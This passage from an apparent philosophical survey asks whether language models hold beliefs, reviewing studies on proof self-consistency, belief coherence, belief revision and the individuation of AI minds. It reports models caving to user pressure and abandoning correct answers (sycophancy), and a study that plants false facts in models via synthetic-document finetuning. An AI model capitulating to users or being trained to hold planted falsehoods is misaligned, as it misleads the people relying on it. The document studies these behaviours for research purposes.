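A model's derivation can also conflict with the model's opinion of the separate steps. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) had models write proofs for 300 problems in the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", and used a program to check every step. Some of the mistakes were elementary. GPT-5.2 concluded A15 from "A16 or A15", which is like concluding that the liver clears M because either the kidneys or the liver must. Gemini 3.1 concluded A4 from A10 and "if A4, then A10".

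Arkoudas and Batzoglou then took every proof in which one of nine leading models had made a logical error. They picked one faulty step from each proof and asked the model that wrote it whether the step was valid. The models rejected all of these steps and gave correct counterexamples. They also rated the steps as easy to judge, with averages between 1.15 and 1.74 on a scale from 1 (trivial) to 5 (very hard).

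To measure this kind of conflict, Arkoudas and Batzoglou define an Epistemic Stability Index. It rests on an idea close to Levi's and Brandom's commitments, that giving one answer obliges a system to give certain others. A model that names Paris as the capital of France, for example, may not go on to place Paris in Portugal. The index compares two sets of answers from the same model. If one set contains n answers, and k of them conflict with something in the other set, the plain version of the index is

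1 − k/n.

The published scores use a curve that penalises the first few conflicts more heavily:

ESI = 1 − log(1 + 5k/n) / log 6.

Suppose a model writes ten proofs, and two of them contain a step that the model rejects when shown it alone. The plain index is then 0.80 and the published one is 0.61. Both indexes are 1 for a model with no conflicts and 0 for a model whose proofs all conflict with its own judgements.

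GPT-5.2 had the highest published score, 0.62, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 had the lowest, 0.27. Of the 300 proofs GPT-5.2 wrote, 58 conflicted with its own judgements, or 19 per cent. Arkoudas and Batzoglou read its score as a chance of nearly 40 per cent that a proof would conflict in this way, but that higher figure comes from the curve. Five of the nine models score below 0.5, but only Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 contradicted themselves in more than half of their proofs. The true rates could be somewhat higher, because the count leaves out any valid steps that a model would wrongly reject.

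GPT-5.2 made a logical error in fewer than one line in a hundred, which looks more like a slip than a belief that "A16 or A15" implies A15. Arkoudas and Batzoglou think that no competent mathematician would make such mistakes, since a beginner who did not understand "or" would get it wrong in isolation too. This seems too strong, because people drop minus signs in long calculations and see the mistake as soon as someone points to it.

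If these are slips, a single line in a long derivation is weak evidence that the system accepts that line. An assistant might argue for forty lines that M is unsafe for Ana and include one step that it would reject if asked about it separately. Its conclusion then depends on something it does not accept, even if it states the conclusion with confidence. Arkoudas and Batzoglou point out that this instability is also useful, because a model that can recognise its own mistakes can correct them when asked to check its work. A model that made the same mistake in both settings would be more stable but harder to correct.

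### One degree of belief behind sixteen answers

Contradictions show where a model's answers fail to fit together, but not how well they fit overall. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked whether a single number, which they interpret as a degree of belief, can account for a model's answers to many different questions about the same case. They tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three domains:

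- The model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease.
- It read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to find out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and judged one of the players.
- It read the materials of a social science experiment and forecast which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

Each case came with 16 questions. Three asked how likely something was, such as kidney disease, and the model answered with a number, a range or a phrase like "somewhat likely". One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve, in four matched groups of three, asked for a decision on stated terms. In one question from such a group, the model had to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least one third. In another, it had to treat a missed case as twice as bad as a needless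 test. In the third, it had to decide whether to take a bet that gained 2 points if the patient had the disease and lost 1 point otherwise.

These three requests call for the same choice. If p is the probability of disease, the bet is worth taking when 2p > 1 − p, or p > 1/3. In general, a bet that gains r points or loses 1 is worth taking when p is above 1/(r + 1). Smolin and Wilder used gains of 2, 4, 9 and 19 points, which correspond to thresholds of 33.3, 20, 10 and 5 per cent.

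They then fitted a statistical model in which every case has a hidden degree of belief z, between 0 and 1, and each yes-or-no answer depends on z alone:

logit P(yes to question j) = αⱼ + βⱼ logit(z), where logit(x) = log(x / (1 − x)).

βⱼ must be positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. Together αⱼ and βⱼ determine the threshold, the value of z at which "yes" and "no" are equally likely. A larger βⱼ makes the switch between them sharper. For a question with a threshold of one third, if βⱼ is 1, the model says "yes" 67 per cent of the time when z is 0.5 and 33 per cent of the time when z is 0.2. If βⱼ is 5, the figures are 97 and 3 per cent. The language model's stated probabilities are assumed to scatter around z itself.

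As a test, Smolin and Wilder inferred z for new cases from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by how often they put two cases in the right order, so guessing would score 0.5. Highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95. Less capable models scored much lower, and scores generally rose with general capability. Adding a second hidden number or using more flexible curves did not improve the predictions, so there was no sign that a model had, for example, one opinion for betting and another for screening.

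For the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the answers combined. One can therefore learn a lot about how a strong model will act on a question by asking it how probable the answer is. This works much less well with weak models.

A high prediction score does not show that the answers agree with one another, because αⱼ and βⱼ can differ for every question. Suppose a model gives disease a probability of 60 per cent but turns down the bet that pays 2 points, which has an expected gain of 2 × 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8 points. If it bets only when the probability is at least 70 per cent, its behaviour is easy to predict but does not match its stated probability.

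To find such mismatches, Smolin and Wilder compared the thresholds models used with those in their instructions. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, used different thresholds for equivalent requests, as did Qwen3 32B to a lesser degree. Weaker models often needed a stronger belief to accept a bet than to make the same decision in another form. These effects were largely absent in the strongest models, such as GPT-5.6 Terra. Smolin and Wilder also fitted one shared α and β to two kinds of request and used them to predict answers to the third, and did the same across the three domains. The predictions stayed accurate for the most capable models but got considerably worse for the rest.

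Smolin and Wilder suggest that weaker models also have degrees of belief, but not in the form of probabilities. Similarly, a nurse may know which of two patients is more at risk but be very bad at putting a probability on either risk.

The strong models could have given coherent answers by repeating a calculation reliably, without keeping any belief from one question to the next. Every question came with the full case, and the model had to write out its reasoning before it answered, so it could estimate the probability afresh each time and compare it with the threshold it had been given. This possibility hardly matters to an interpretationist, but a representationalist would still want to find an internal state. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that they are evidence of belief.

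The experiment also concerns uncertain judgements from evidence rather than conclusions that follow from premises, but its method would also work for the latter. Researchers could give the assistant A, B and Ana's records, ask for the probability that M is unsafe for her, and then ask for a prescription, a bet and a decision about whether to warn her carer. If a single probability predicted all of these answers, it would be much better evidence of a belief about M than any single "therefore".

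### Reasoning again from the start

A model may reason differently about the same case each time, because sampling is random. Smolin and Wilder measured how much this matters with two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each of 30 cases per domain, they had each model write five separate pieces of reasoning without asking it for a number. They then sampled five estimates of the outcome's probability, continuing from the end of each piece. This gave 30 × 5 × 5 = 750 probabilities for each model in each domain.

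If the reasoning made no difference, answers that followed the same text would be no more alike than answers that followed different texts. Smolin and Wilder calculated the share of the variation that depends on the text:

share = variance between texts / (variance between texts + variance within texts).

Suppose a model's stated probabilities for one patient cluster around 0.2 after it writes one piece of reasoning and around 0.4 after it writes another, and typically stray by 0.1 from the centre of their cluster. The variance is then 0.01 between the clusters and 0.01 within them, so differences in the reasoning account for half of the total. Smolin and Wilder found that about half of the variation in a model's stated probabilities for the same case came from the reasoning it had happened to write.

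A further experiment sampled 20 pieces of reasoning per case and asked all 16 questions after each one. Answers that followed one piece of reasoning helped predict the answers that followed another, so the model's separate attempts had a good deal in common. Answers that followed the same piece generally predicted each other better, sometimes by a wide margin.

If the assistant tells the carer that M is probably unsafe and tells the nurse that it is probably safe, it may have reasoned its way to a different view each time, and each conversation could be coherent throughout. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports a similar pattern. The probabilities that models gave in different conversations often broke basic rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of all the alternatives must add up to 1, or that two descriptions of the same event must have the same probability. Stronger models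 were mostly coherent within a single dialogue, but this is an easier test because a model that can see its earlier answers can adjust later ones to match.

*Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) drops the assumption of a single coherent view and treats a language model as a mixture of views, each with its own probability. Averaging a model's answers can hide this mixture. An assistant that gives C a probability of 0.5 in every conversation has the same average as one that is certain of C in half its conversations and certain of the opposite in the other half, but only the first is ever unsure whether M is safe for Ana. Smolin and Wilder's two models fall between these extremes, since their separate attempts differed but still had much in common.

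### What a model says and what it chooses

Other experiments have found gaps between the probabilities a model states and the decisions it makes. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks. Each model stated the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate context, diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or declined to decide.

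Their main test requires no assumption about the model's preferences. If the probability a model states reflects everything it has worked out about a patient, its decision should not help predict whether the patient is ill once that probability is known. Suppose a model gives each patient in a group a 30 per cent probability of having a condition, but diagnoses it in only some of them. If the patients it diagnoses turn out to be ill more often than the others, its decisions contain information that its stated probability left out.

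All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, mostly by modest margins. Knowing the decision as well as the probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by an average of 15 per cent for Llama 4 Scout and 5 to 6 per cent for the other models. Yamin and colleagues also checked whether decisions shifted in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. The decisions clearly did so in nine combinations and clearly did not in only one, Llama 4 Scout on the fever task.

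Some of this gap may be noise. The model made the decision in a separate context, so it was judging the same patient afresh, and that can add information just as a doctor's second look on another day can. Smolin and Wilder ran a related check using the degree of belief they had inferred from all 16 answers. For highly capable models, the decisions added very little information about the true outcome beyond that inferred belief. A single stated probability is perhaps best seen as an imperfect measure of what a model thinks.

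Yamin and colleagues also tested whether the probabilities agree among themselves. Suppose an assistant says that M has a 10 per cent chance of harming Ana if her kidneys work normally and a 50 per cent chance if they do not, and gives a 70 per cent probability to their working normally. It should then put the overall chance of harm at

0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.22.

An assistant that answers 0.35 has contradicted itself. The models typically made larger errors of this kind than a statistical program trained on the real data. A model's decisions can match its stated probabilities fairly consistently even when those probabilities do not add up.

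A model's stated reasons fit its choices less well than its probabilities do. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between two options, such as two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on efficacy, safety, adherence and durability. The models also had to name the attribute that mattered most. The researchers tested four fairly small models, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B, each with and without extended reasoning.

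Freedman and Toni estimated from several thousand choices how much weight a model gave each attribute. Suppose the weights are 1.5 for efficacy and 1.0 for safety. If one drug is two levels safer and the other is one level more effective, safety contributes 2 × 1.0 = 2.0 in favour of the safer drug and efficacy contributes 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 against it. On this estimate, the model will choose the safer drug, mainly because of its safety.

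The estimated weights predicted 80.4 per cent of new choices, but the main reason they implied matched the one the model named in only 61.0 per cent of cases. The stated reason differed from the estimated one 42 per cent of the time when two attributes mattered almost equally, and 11 per cent of the time when one clearly mattered most. The models did not name attributes at random, since they almost never gave the symmetry of the packaging as their reason when Freedman and Toni replaced durability with it.

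Freedman and Toni took 314 cases in which the stated and estimated reasons differed, and removed attributes from the descriptions to find out which reason was closer to the truth. Removing the estimated reason changed the choice in 59.2 per cent of cases, and removing the stated reason changed it in 36.0 per cent. So the stated reasons often had some influence, but usually less than the estimated ones. An assistant might consistently act as if M were unsafe for Ana and still be wrong about which fact in her record led it to avoid M.

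### Changing a probability in the light of evidence

The rule for revising a degree of belief is Bayes' theorem, which for a claim C and new evidence E is

P(C | E) = P(E | C) × P(C) / P(E).

Suppose the assistant gives a probability of 0.5 to C, the conclusion that M is unsafe for Ana. Ana then develops a rash. The assistant estimates that 60 per cent of patients for whom M is unsafe get such a rash, and 20 per cent of other patients. It should raise the probability of C to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75. If it answers 0.95, that is inconsistent with its earlier figures.

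*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable pretrained models update their beliefs more consistently with the theorem. Consistency also depends on the method researchers use to have a model take in evidence. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, measured how far several such methods depart from Bayes' theorem. Some produced nearly perfect updates, while others seemed to follow a rule of thumb that the model had learned.

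The rules of thumb often led to better results than exact calculation did. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong in places. If the assistant's figures for the rash are badly off, an exact calculation from them will give a bad answer, and the assistant may do better by ignoring them. This kind of incoherence is poor evidence that a model has no belief about M, because it may only mean that the numbers the model states are a bad summary of what it has learned about drugs and rashes.

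### How much incoherence can a believer have?

People's beliefs are not always coherent either. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, most people who read a description of Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, thought it more probable that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller. That can't be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. We don't conclude that these people have no beliefs about Linda. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* found that models' judgements depart from the rules of probability in systematic ways that resemble human errors. Such errors alone therefore don't rule out belief in a model.

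The comparison with people does not justify every inconsistency, and TinyLlama's "yes" to almost everything is different from the mistake about Linda. People who make that mistake still have a definite picture of Linda, and an observer who knows that picture can predict much of what else they will say about her. An observer learns almost nothing from TinyLlama's "yes" about what it takes the premises to show, because it would probably have said "yes" to the opposite as well. Smolin and Wilder's approach captures this difference because it works despite errors and odd thresholds as long as one degree of belief still predicts the answers, but fails when the answers have nothing in common.

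The need to predict what a system will do also suggests how much its answers can vary. In the earlier example, M would do Ana 100 units of harm if it is unsafe and is better than the next drug by 5 units, so the assistant should avoid M whenever the probability of harm is above 0.05. Its stated probability could vary between 0.4 and 0.7 across conversations without changing what it prescribes. If the other drugs stopped working and M's advantage rose to 50 units, the threshold would be 0.5, and the same assistant would prescribe M in some conversations and refuse it in others. A pharmacist could reasonably say in the first case that the assistant considers M too risky for Ana, but could not say in the second what the assistant thinks she should do.

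## Does a system keep its conclusion under challenge and use it later?

A system that accepts a conclusion keeps using it after the derivation ends. It gives the conclusion up for a good reason, but not because someone is displeased. Suppose the prescribing assistant starts from the rule about medicines the kidneys clear (A) and the claim that M is one of them (B), and derives that M is unsafe for Ana (C). If it accepts C, it should leave M off later lists of Ana's medicines without being reminded.

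Suppose a pharmacist then shows the assistant a handbook entry listing M as cleared by the liver. Withdrawing C would be warranted, because C rested on B. If the assistant has no other evidence against M and still insists that M is unsafe for Ana, it is being stubborn. If it withdraws C when Ana's brother says only "I'm sure you're wrong about that", it has capitulated. Researchers call this tendency to side with the user sycophancy. The assistant might use the same words to withdraw C for the pharmacist and for the brother, so a retraction is hard to interpret without knowing what prompted it.

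### How deeply can a model hold an implanted fact?

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted false facts in language models and tested how far the models treated them as real knowledge. They call this "belief depth" and divide it into three parts. Generality means the model uses the claim in tasks only indirectly related to it. Robustness means the model keeps the claim after scrutinizing it and when others challenge it. Internal representation concerns whether the model's activations for the claim resemble those for true statements.

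The 24 facts fell into four classes of plausibility:

- Events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025. Nothing in the training data contradicts these.
- Earlier events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022.
- Subtle technical falsehoods, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air.
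- Egregious falsehoods, such as that gravity follows an inverse-cube law.

Slocum and colleagues compared three ways of implanting each fact, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. For prompting, they had another model write 20 persuasive sets of standing instructions and used the most effective one. For mechanistic editing, they changed selected weights to replace one answer with another, such as 350°F with 450°F as the best temperature for baking a cake. For synthetic document finetuning, they trained the model on 40,000 AI-written articles, textbook passages and other documents that took the fact for granted, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

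To test generality in the cake example, researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for bakery kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompted and document-trained models tended to use the implanted temperature in these tasks. Mechanistic editing mostly failed, often changing one consequence of a fact but not the others.

When challenged, prompted models often gave up the implanted fact, while document-trained models kept most facts, apart from some of the egregious ones. Slocum and colleagues told each model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the errors in a passage that agreed with the implanted fact, and had another model argue against the fact for four turns. Document-trained models sometimes tried to persuade the model arguing against them. Extra reasoning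 made little difference. A document-trained Qwen3-32B noted that 350°F is the common advice for cakes, but still settled on 450°F.

Ordinary truth probes classified most facts implanted by prompting or documents as true, and the real facts they replaced as false. A stricter test put 20 false and 20 true facts into a smaller model and searched for any direction in its activations that separated false statements from true ones across all subjects. The resulting probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but none of the document-implanted events from after the training data ended and only two of the five earlier events. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary text does, so detecting an implanted fact does not prove that the model disbelieves it. One probe relied partly on features linked to hypothetical scenarios, so the model may represent some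 implanted facts somewhat like suppositions.

These results are good evidence that training can make a model rely on a claim widely and persistently. But every implanted fact was false, so the robustness tests reward resisting correct arguments. A model trained on 40,000 documents has some justification for trusting them over one critic. An assistant that kept believing C in the same way after seeing the handbook entry would be stubborn, even though its belief would count as deep by this measure.

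### What does the gravity model accept?

Slocum and colleagues trained one of the models in their experiment on documents that said gravity weakens with the cube of distance. Under that law, doubling the distance between two bodies would cut the pull to an eighth. Gravity actually weakens with the square of distance, so the pull falls to a quarter. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, but when asked to criticise a text that stated the law, it correctly called the law false.

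The model uses the inverse-cube law as a premise in calculations, and implanted beliefs about gravity affected estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. In Cohen's sense, this looks like a policy of using the claim, similar to that of the lawyer who reasons from her client's innocence in court but not outside it. But the lawyer knows that she doubts her client and could explain why she sets the doubt aside. Nothing in these results indicates that the model keeps track of a conflict between what it calculates with and what it would say on reflection. It may have learned both laws, with the wording of the request determining which one it uses.

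The request for criticism was also leading, because it implied that the text contained a mistake. Researchers could test whether this explains the criticism by asking the same model to criticise a text that states the correct law. If the model called that law wrong too, it would only be finding fault because it was asked to. If it rejected only the inverse-cube law, it would still have the information that this law is false.

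The model is probably best described as accepting the inverse-cube law for calculation but not believing it without qualification. A teacher told simply that the model believes the law would expect it to approve a textbook containing the mistake. Similarly, an assistant might keep M off all Ana's prescriptions but mark "M is unsafe for Ana" as an error when a doctor asks it to review her notes. The hospital could then rely on its prescriptions but not its reviews.

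### Should a belief survive a challenge the believer cannot answer?

In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tried to talk models out of claims that almost nobody doubts: the Earth is round, the Apollo landings happened, Madrid is the capital of Spain, evolution is true, and 2 + 2 = 4. They tested eight models available in October 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, and eight successors in February 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.

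The researchers pressured the model by attacking its claim to know anything, appealing to friendship and trust, exploiting its earlier concessions and criticising its way of arguing. They never offered evidence about the Earth, Spain or arithmetic. A model was counted as capitulating if it endorsed the false claim or openly suspended judgement about the true one, but not if it only admitted to being less than completely certain.

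Sokol and colleagues got every model in both groups to give in eventually. Social pressure was enough for the older models, which usually gave in within three to eight turns. Some of the newer ones resisted that pressure, pointed out the contradiction they were being led into and rejected the premise behind it. They eventually gave in to arguments about whether they were in a position to know things. Typically, a model conceded that its confidence only reflected its training data, applied this concession to the claim at issue and abandoned the claim.

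The researchers take their criterion from accounts of core beliefs, which are beliefs that many of a person's other beliefs depend on. They expect a person to keep a core belief even when she cannot answer an argument against it. For example, a student who cannot refute the argument that she might be dreaming still catches her bus home. According to Sokol and colleagues, no model kept its claim while admitting that it had no reply to the challenge.

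The criterion is reasonable for general scepticism. If having learned everything from data were a reason to give up 2 + 2 = 4, it would be an equally good reason to give up the sceptic's own premises. But the student might say in the seminar, "I suppose I don't know that I'm awake," and her words would count as capitulation under this test even if she still acted as though she were awake and caught the bus. The experiment measured what models said, not whether they would then add up a bill incorrectly. Adding tasks like those Slocum and colleagues used would show whether the models' behaviour had changed outside the conversation.

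Sokol and colleagues similarly caution that models may have given in because they were going along with the user, following instructions or losing track of what they had said. A model counted as giving in if it did so in at least one of five runs, so the results do not measure how often models give in. The researchers did not test people under the same pressure or try less central claims for comparison. They conclude that these five claims did not behave like core beliefs in these conversations, and leave open whether models have core beliefs.

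### What carries over to derived conclusions?

A model stores an implanted fact in its weights after thousands of repetitions, and a well-known fact after far more. A conclusion the assistant derived a minute ago exists only in its context, so the closest comparison in the implanting experiment is prompting, which also works through the context. Prompted claims guided related tasks but often collapsed under challenge, and a derived conclusion may well do the same. The comparison is imperfect because the prompted falsehoods often conflicted with what the model had learned, whereas a model's training contains nothing about Ana.

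A model should also treat the two kinds of claim differently. No argument in an ordinary conversation should persuade it that 2 + 2 = 5, but one handbook entry may be enough to overturn C. The assistant would be capitulating if it withdrew C in response to the sceptical arguments that moved models on arithmetic, because those arguments have no particular bearing on kidneys or on M. Researchers have to vary the reasons for a conclusion to find out whether a model responds to them.

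### Pressure and evidence

Many tests of sycophancy count how often a model changes its answer after a user objects, so they don't distinguish warranted revision from capitulation. *FIGS* (2026) describes 55 conversations in which the user presents valid new evidence partway through. A metric based on whether the model changed sides recorded a sycophantic flip in 25 of them, but a judge that considered the evidence approved the model's behaviour in 14 of those 25.

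Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured how often four small open models abandoned correct answers when challenged and how often they corrected wrong ones when given evidence. When a model had answered correctly, a user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether it was sure. When it had answered wrongly, it received a note containing evidence for the right answer. Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 70.5 per cent of its correct answers and corrected 60.7 per cent of its wrong ones. Qwen3-8B abandoned 17.1 per cent and corrected 53.7 per cent.

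Llama's corrections are weak evidence that it understood the notes, because the pressure also supplied an answer. A model that adopted whatever answer it was given next would do well on correction and badly on pressure. Qwen's results are harder to explain this way. Still, all four models corrected themselves less often when the same note, with the same evidence, was presented as the user's opinion.

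Training a model to resist pressure can also make it less likely to correct its mistakes. On a fact-checking task, Ma and colleagues reduced the rate at which Llama 3.1 8B abandoned correct answers by 32.9 percentage points, but the rate at which it corrected wrong answers fell by 53.7 points. The internal components behind the two behaviours overlapped substantially, which may be why training one often harmed the other.

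Larger models differ in which kind of pressure changes their answers. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed conversations with eleven frontier models, with and without the user's objection. On moral questions, GPT-5-mini reversed its verdict 38.1 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, but only 4.7 points more often when the user mildly disputed the answer without offering another. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13.1 and 21.7 points. Neither kind of pressure made Claude Opus 5 reverse its verdict more often.

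Models changed their verdicts far more often on questions where their answers already varied from sample to sample. This is partly sensible, since an undecided person has less reason to hold firm. *Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* proposes, as a modest standard, that a model should not on average defer more often when it is more confident. An assistant that gave up C when nearly certain of it, but defended C when it had doubts, would violate this standard regardless of how often it deferred overall.

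When Huang and Zhang tested models on arithmetic, one model reworked the problem after an objection and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without writing out any work. The researchers also placed derivations in the conversation as if the model had written them. These could lead a model to keep a wrong answer as well as a right one, so a model that stands by its conclusion after a long derivation may be relying more on the derivation's presence than on its quality.

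An objection that gives no reason can still be useful if it prompts a model to check its work. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that such objections made models abandon correct answers but did not lead them to repair wrong ones. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that the effect depends largely on how long a reply the model may write, because a model with room to reason can take the objection as a prompt to correct itself. If Ana's brother said only that he disagreed, the assistant could reasonably reread her records. If it found that the liver clears M, it would be justified in withdrawing C, even though the brother gave it no reason to.

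### What happens when a premise is withdrawn?

Withdrawing a premise does not always require withdrawing the conclusion. Suppose the assistant has a second reason for C, which is that Ana is allergic to M. If E₀ is its original evidence and R is the part that somebody withdraws, the remaining evidence is

E₁ = E₀ without R.

The assistant should keep C if C still follows from E₁, so it should keep C after B is withdrawn as long as the allergy stands. Without the allergy, C loses its support, but M may still be unsafe.

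Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested this directly in ten open models with 4 to 32 billion weights. In the simplest task, a model had to choose the candidate who had priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. Every model chose correctly at first. The researchers then withdrew the statement about priority and asked again. When another candidate had the highest score, the models switched to that candidate 93.1 per cent of the time. When the original choice also had the highest score, the models kept it only 46.7 per cent of the time.

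Letting the models write brief reasoning raised the 46.7 per cent figure to 74.5 per cent. Some of that reasoning treated the candidate who had lost priority as disqualified and compared only the others. Similarly, in ordinary conversation, a pharmacist who says "forget what I said about the kidneys" often means that M is fine after all. That may explain some of the errors, but the task's instructions stated exactly what to do when nobody had priority.

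The same weakness appeared in logical problems written in ordinary English. The models initially got 63.1 per cent of these conclusions right. After a withdrawal, they were right in 81.3 per cent of cases where the answer should change and 30.9 per cent where it should stay the same. Asking models to review the remaining evidence raised the rate of correctly kept answers by only 3.2 percentage points on average across four tasks. Training on a given task raised the rate on that task by 31.5 to 53.2 points, but training on the candidate task raised it by only 2 to 6 points on the others.

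Models can also err in the opposite direction, by failing to revise a conclusion when they should. Qwen3-4B always switched correctly in the candidate task but did so only 15.4 per cent of the time on a set of rule-based puzzles. It therefore did not generally drop a conclusion when a reason for it disappeared. In *DeltaLogic*, Dhanda (2026) found that Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B never revised correctly when a supporting fact was removed. But the correct answer in those cases was "uncertain", which neither model gave on any revised problem, so they may have been avoiding that answer more than holding on to their conclusions. The test also had only 20 or 30 problems per model.

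AGM, the standard theory of how to revise beliefs, is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. It requires a reasoner to accept the new information, stay consistent and change no more than necessary. *AGM-Bench* tests seven frontier models against such requirements in 2,400 artificial scenarios. The models usually accepted new information and stayed consistent, but they changed too much. Over a series of revisions, they also kept using retracted information and dropped beliefs that the new evidence did not affect. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 handled a single revision better than ordinary chat models but got worse faster over several. In *ReviseQA*, a similar test by Helwe, AlRashed and Orabona in which facts and rules change from turn to turn, models often failed to stay consistent.

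In *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models diagnose faults in electrical circuits from a series of readings, some of which the researchers later corrected. A corrected reading can make a fault possible again after the model has ruled it out. Qwen3.5-9B failed to update properly in 62.7 per cent of these cases, though a case counted as a failure if any of several repeated runs went wrong. Failures became more common as the gap between the mistaken reading and its correction grew. Training with rewards for tracking the evidence cut the failure rate to 15.9 per cent. Training on a different task, in which models had to discover a hidden rule, cut it to 21.4 per cent, so some of what the model learned about revising applied to a task it had not practised.

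### Using the revised conclusion

A system may say it has changed its mind and still act on its old conclusion. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 400 long conversation histories. In one example, a user says he cycles to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. The researchers asked each model whether the user still cycles to work, asked for a bicycle maintenance plan as if he still did, and asked for a commuting plan without mentioning bicycles or the injury.

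When a change in one part of a user's life undermined an assumption about another, as in this case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the outdated assumption 69 per cent of the time when asked directly. It took the change into account in 55 per cent of practical requests, but challenged the assumption in only 14 per cent of requests that took it for granted. The corresponding figures for GPT-5.4 were 9, 17 and 2 per cent. A model may go along with a user's assumption out of politeness, but the commuting request contained no such assumption. The assistant could fail in the same way if it told the pharmacist that it no longer considers M unsafe for Ana and then left M off her next prescription.

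In 1979, the computer scientist Jon Doyle described one remedy, a truth maintenance system, which records the reasons for each conclusion and marks the conclusion as unsupported when those reasons fail. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, apply the idea to the notes that AI systems keep between sessions. When new evidence replaces a note, their software follows recorded links to the notes that depend on it and either flags them for checking or keeps them only as history. In a test with 300 questions, turning off this step raised wrong answers from 3 to 11, a difference too small to rule out chance. The researchers also supplied the links themselves, whereas a working system would have to record them as it reasoned. If the prescribing assistant saved C with a note that it rests on A and B, a correction to B could lead it to recheck C in a later conversation, even if that conversation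 contained nothing else of the original derivation.

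## Is the conclusion held by the model, the conversation or the persona?

Suppose Ana's carer asks the prescribing assistant about M on Monday, and it concludes that M is unsafe for Ana. On Tuesday a nurse starts a new conversation and gives the assistant the same records. Sampling picks a different word early in the reasoning, which then takes another course, and the assistant concludes that M is safe for Ana. The same weights produced both answers, but on Tuesday the assistant had no access to what it wrote on Monday. If a doctor gave both answers, her colleagues would say that she had changed her mind or contradicted herself. To say either about the assistant, they would first have to decide whether the model, the conversation or the character the model was playing gave the answers.

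In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) call this the individuation problem, by which they mean the problem of saying which of a language model's processes and outputs belong to the same mind. Even someone who thinks a model's beliefs are only a useful fiction faces this problem, because she still has to say whose beliefs they are in the fiction.

### From the model to the conversation

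Strictly speaking, a model is only an architecture and a set of weights. Beckmann and Butlin report that Chalmers denies that people talk to the model itself, on the grounds that it is an abstract object that need not be running anywhere, does not change during a conversation, and behaves so differently across contexts that no coherent set of beliefs fits it. It is still natural to credit the model with general knowledge about kidneys, which its weights make available in every conversation, but the weights do not contain the conclusion about Ana.

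A computer running the model does change over time, but it is a poor candidate for the believer. One chip may process many conversations at once, and a service may send successive messages from one conversation to different data centres. If the hardware were the believer, Ana's carer might be talking to one believer in New York and, a minute later, to another in Texas.

An instance is the model together with the text of one conversation, no matter which machines run it. Beckmann and Butlin call this a virtual instance and think it a much better candidate. Chalmers prefers what he calls a thread, which is a series of instances that each take over the conversation's history from the one before. He prefers it because services sometimes switch models in the middle of a conversation, for example by sending a hard question to a slower reasoning model, and a thread continues through the switch.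 He compares two conversations with the same model to the two personalities, one at work and one at home, that some people have in the television series *Severance*.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch denies that any such thing lasts through a conversation. Ten exchanges might run in ten data centres, and Birch thinks that little more than the transcript connects them, so the lasting conversational partner is an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply that this ignores most of what the model computes. For every token, the model stores numbers that its attention mechanism can use when it processes later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction made at token 101 draws on

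8 heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier tokens = 64,000

separate links, each carrying 128 numbers. Some of these numbers seem to encode plans. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "grab it", a representation of "rabbit" became active before Claude had written any of the line, and the line ended with that word.

If a conversation moves to another server running the same model, the new server usually recomputes these numbers from the transcript and gets nearly identical ones. A different model cannot use them and has to compute its own, which may encode a different plan. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a new model brings a new mind, so they prefer the instance to the thread.

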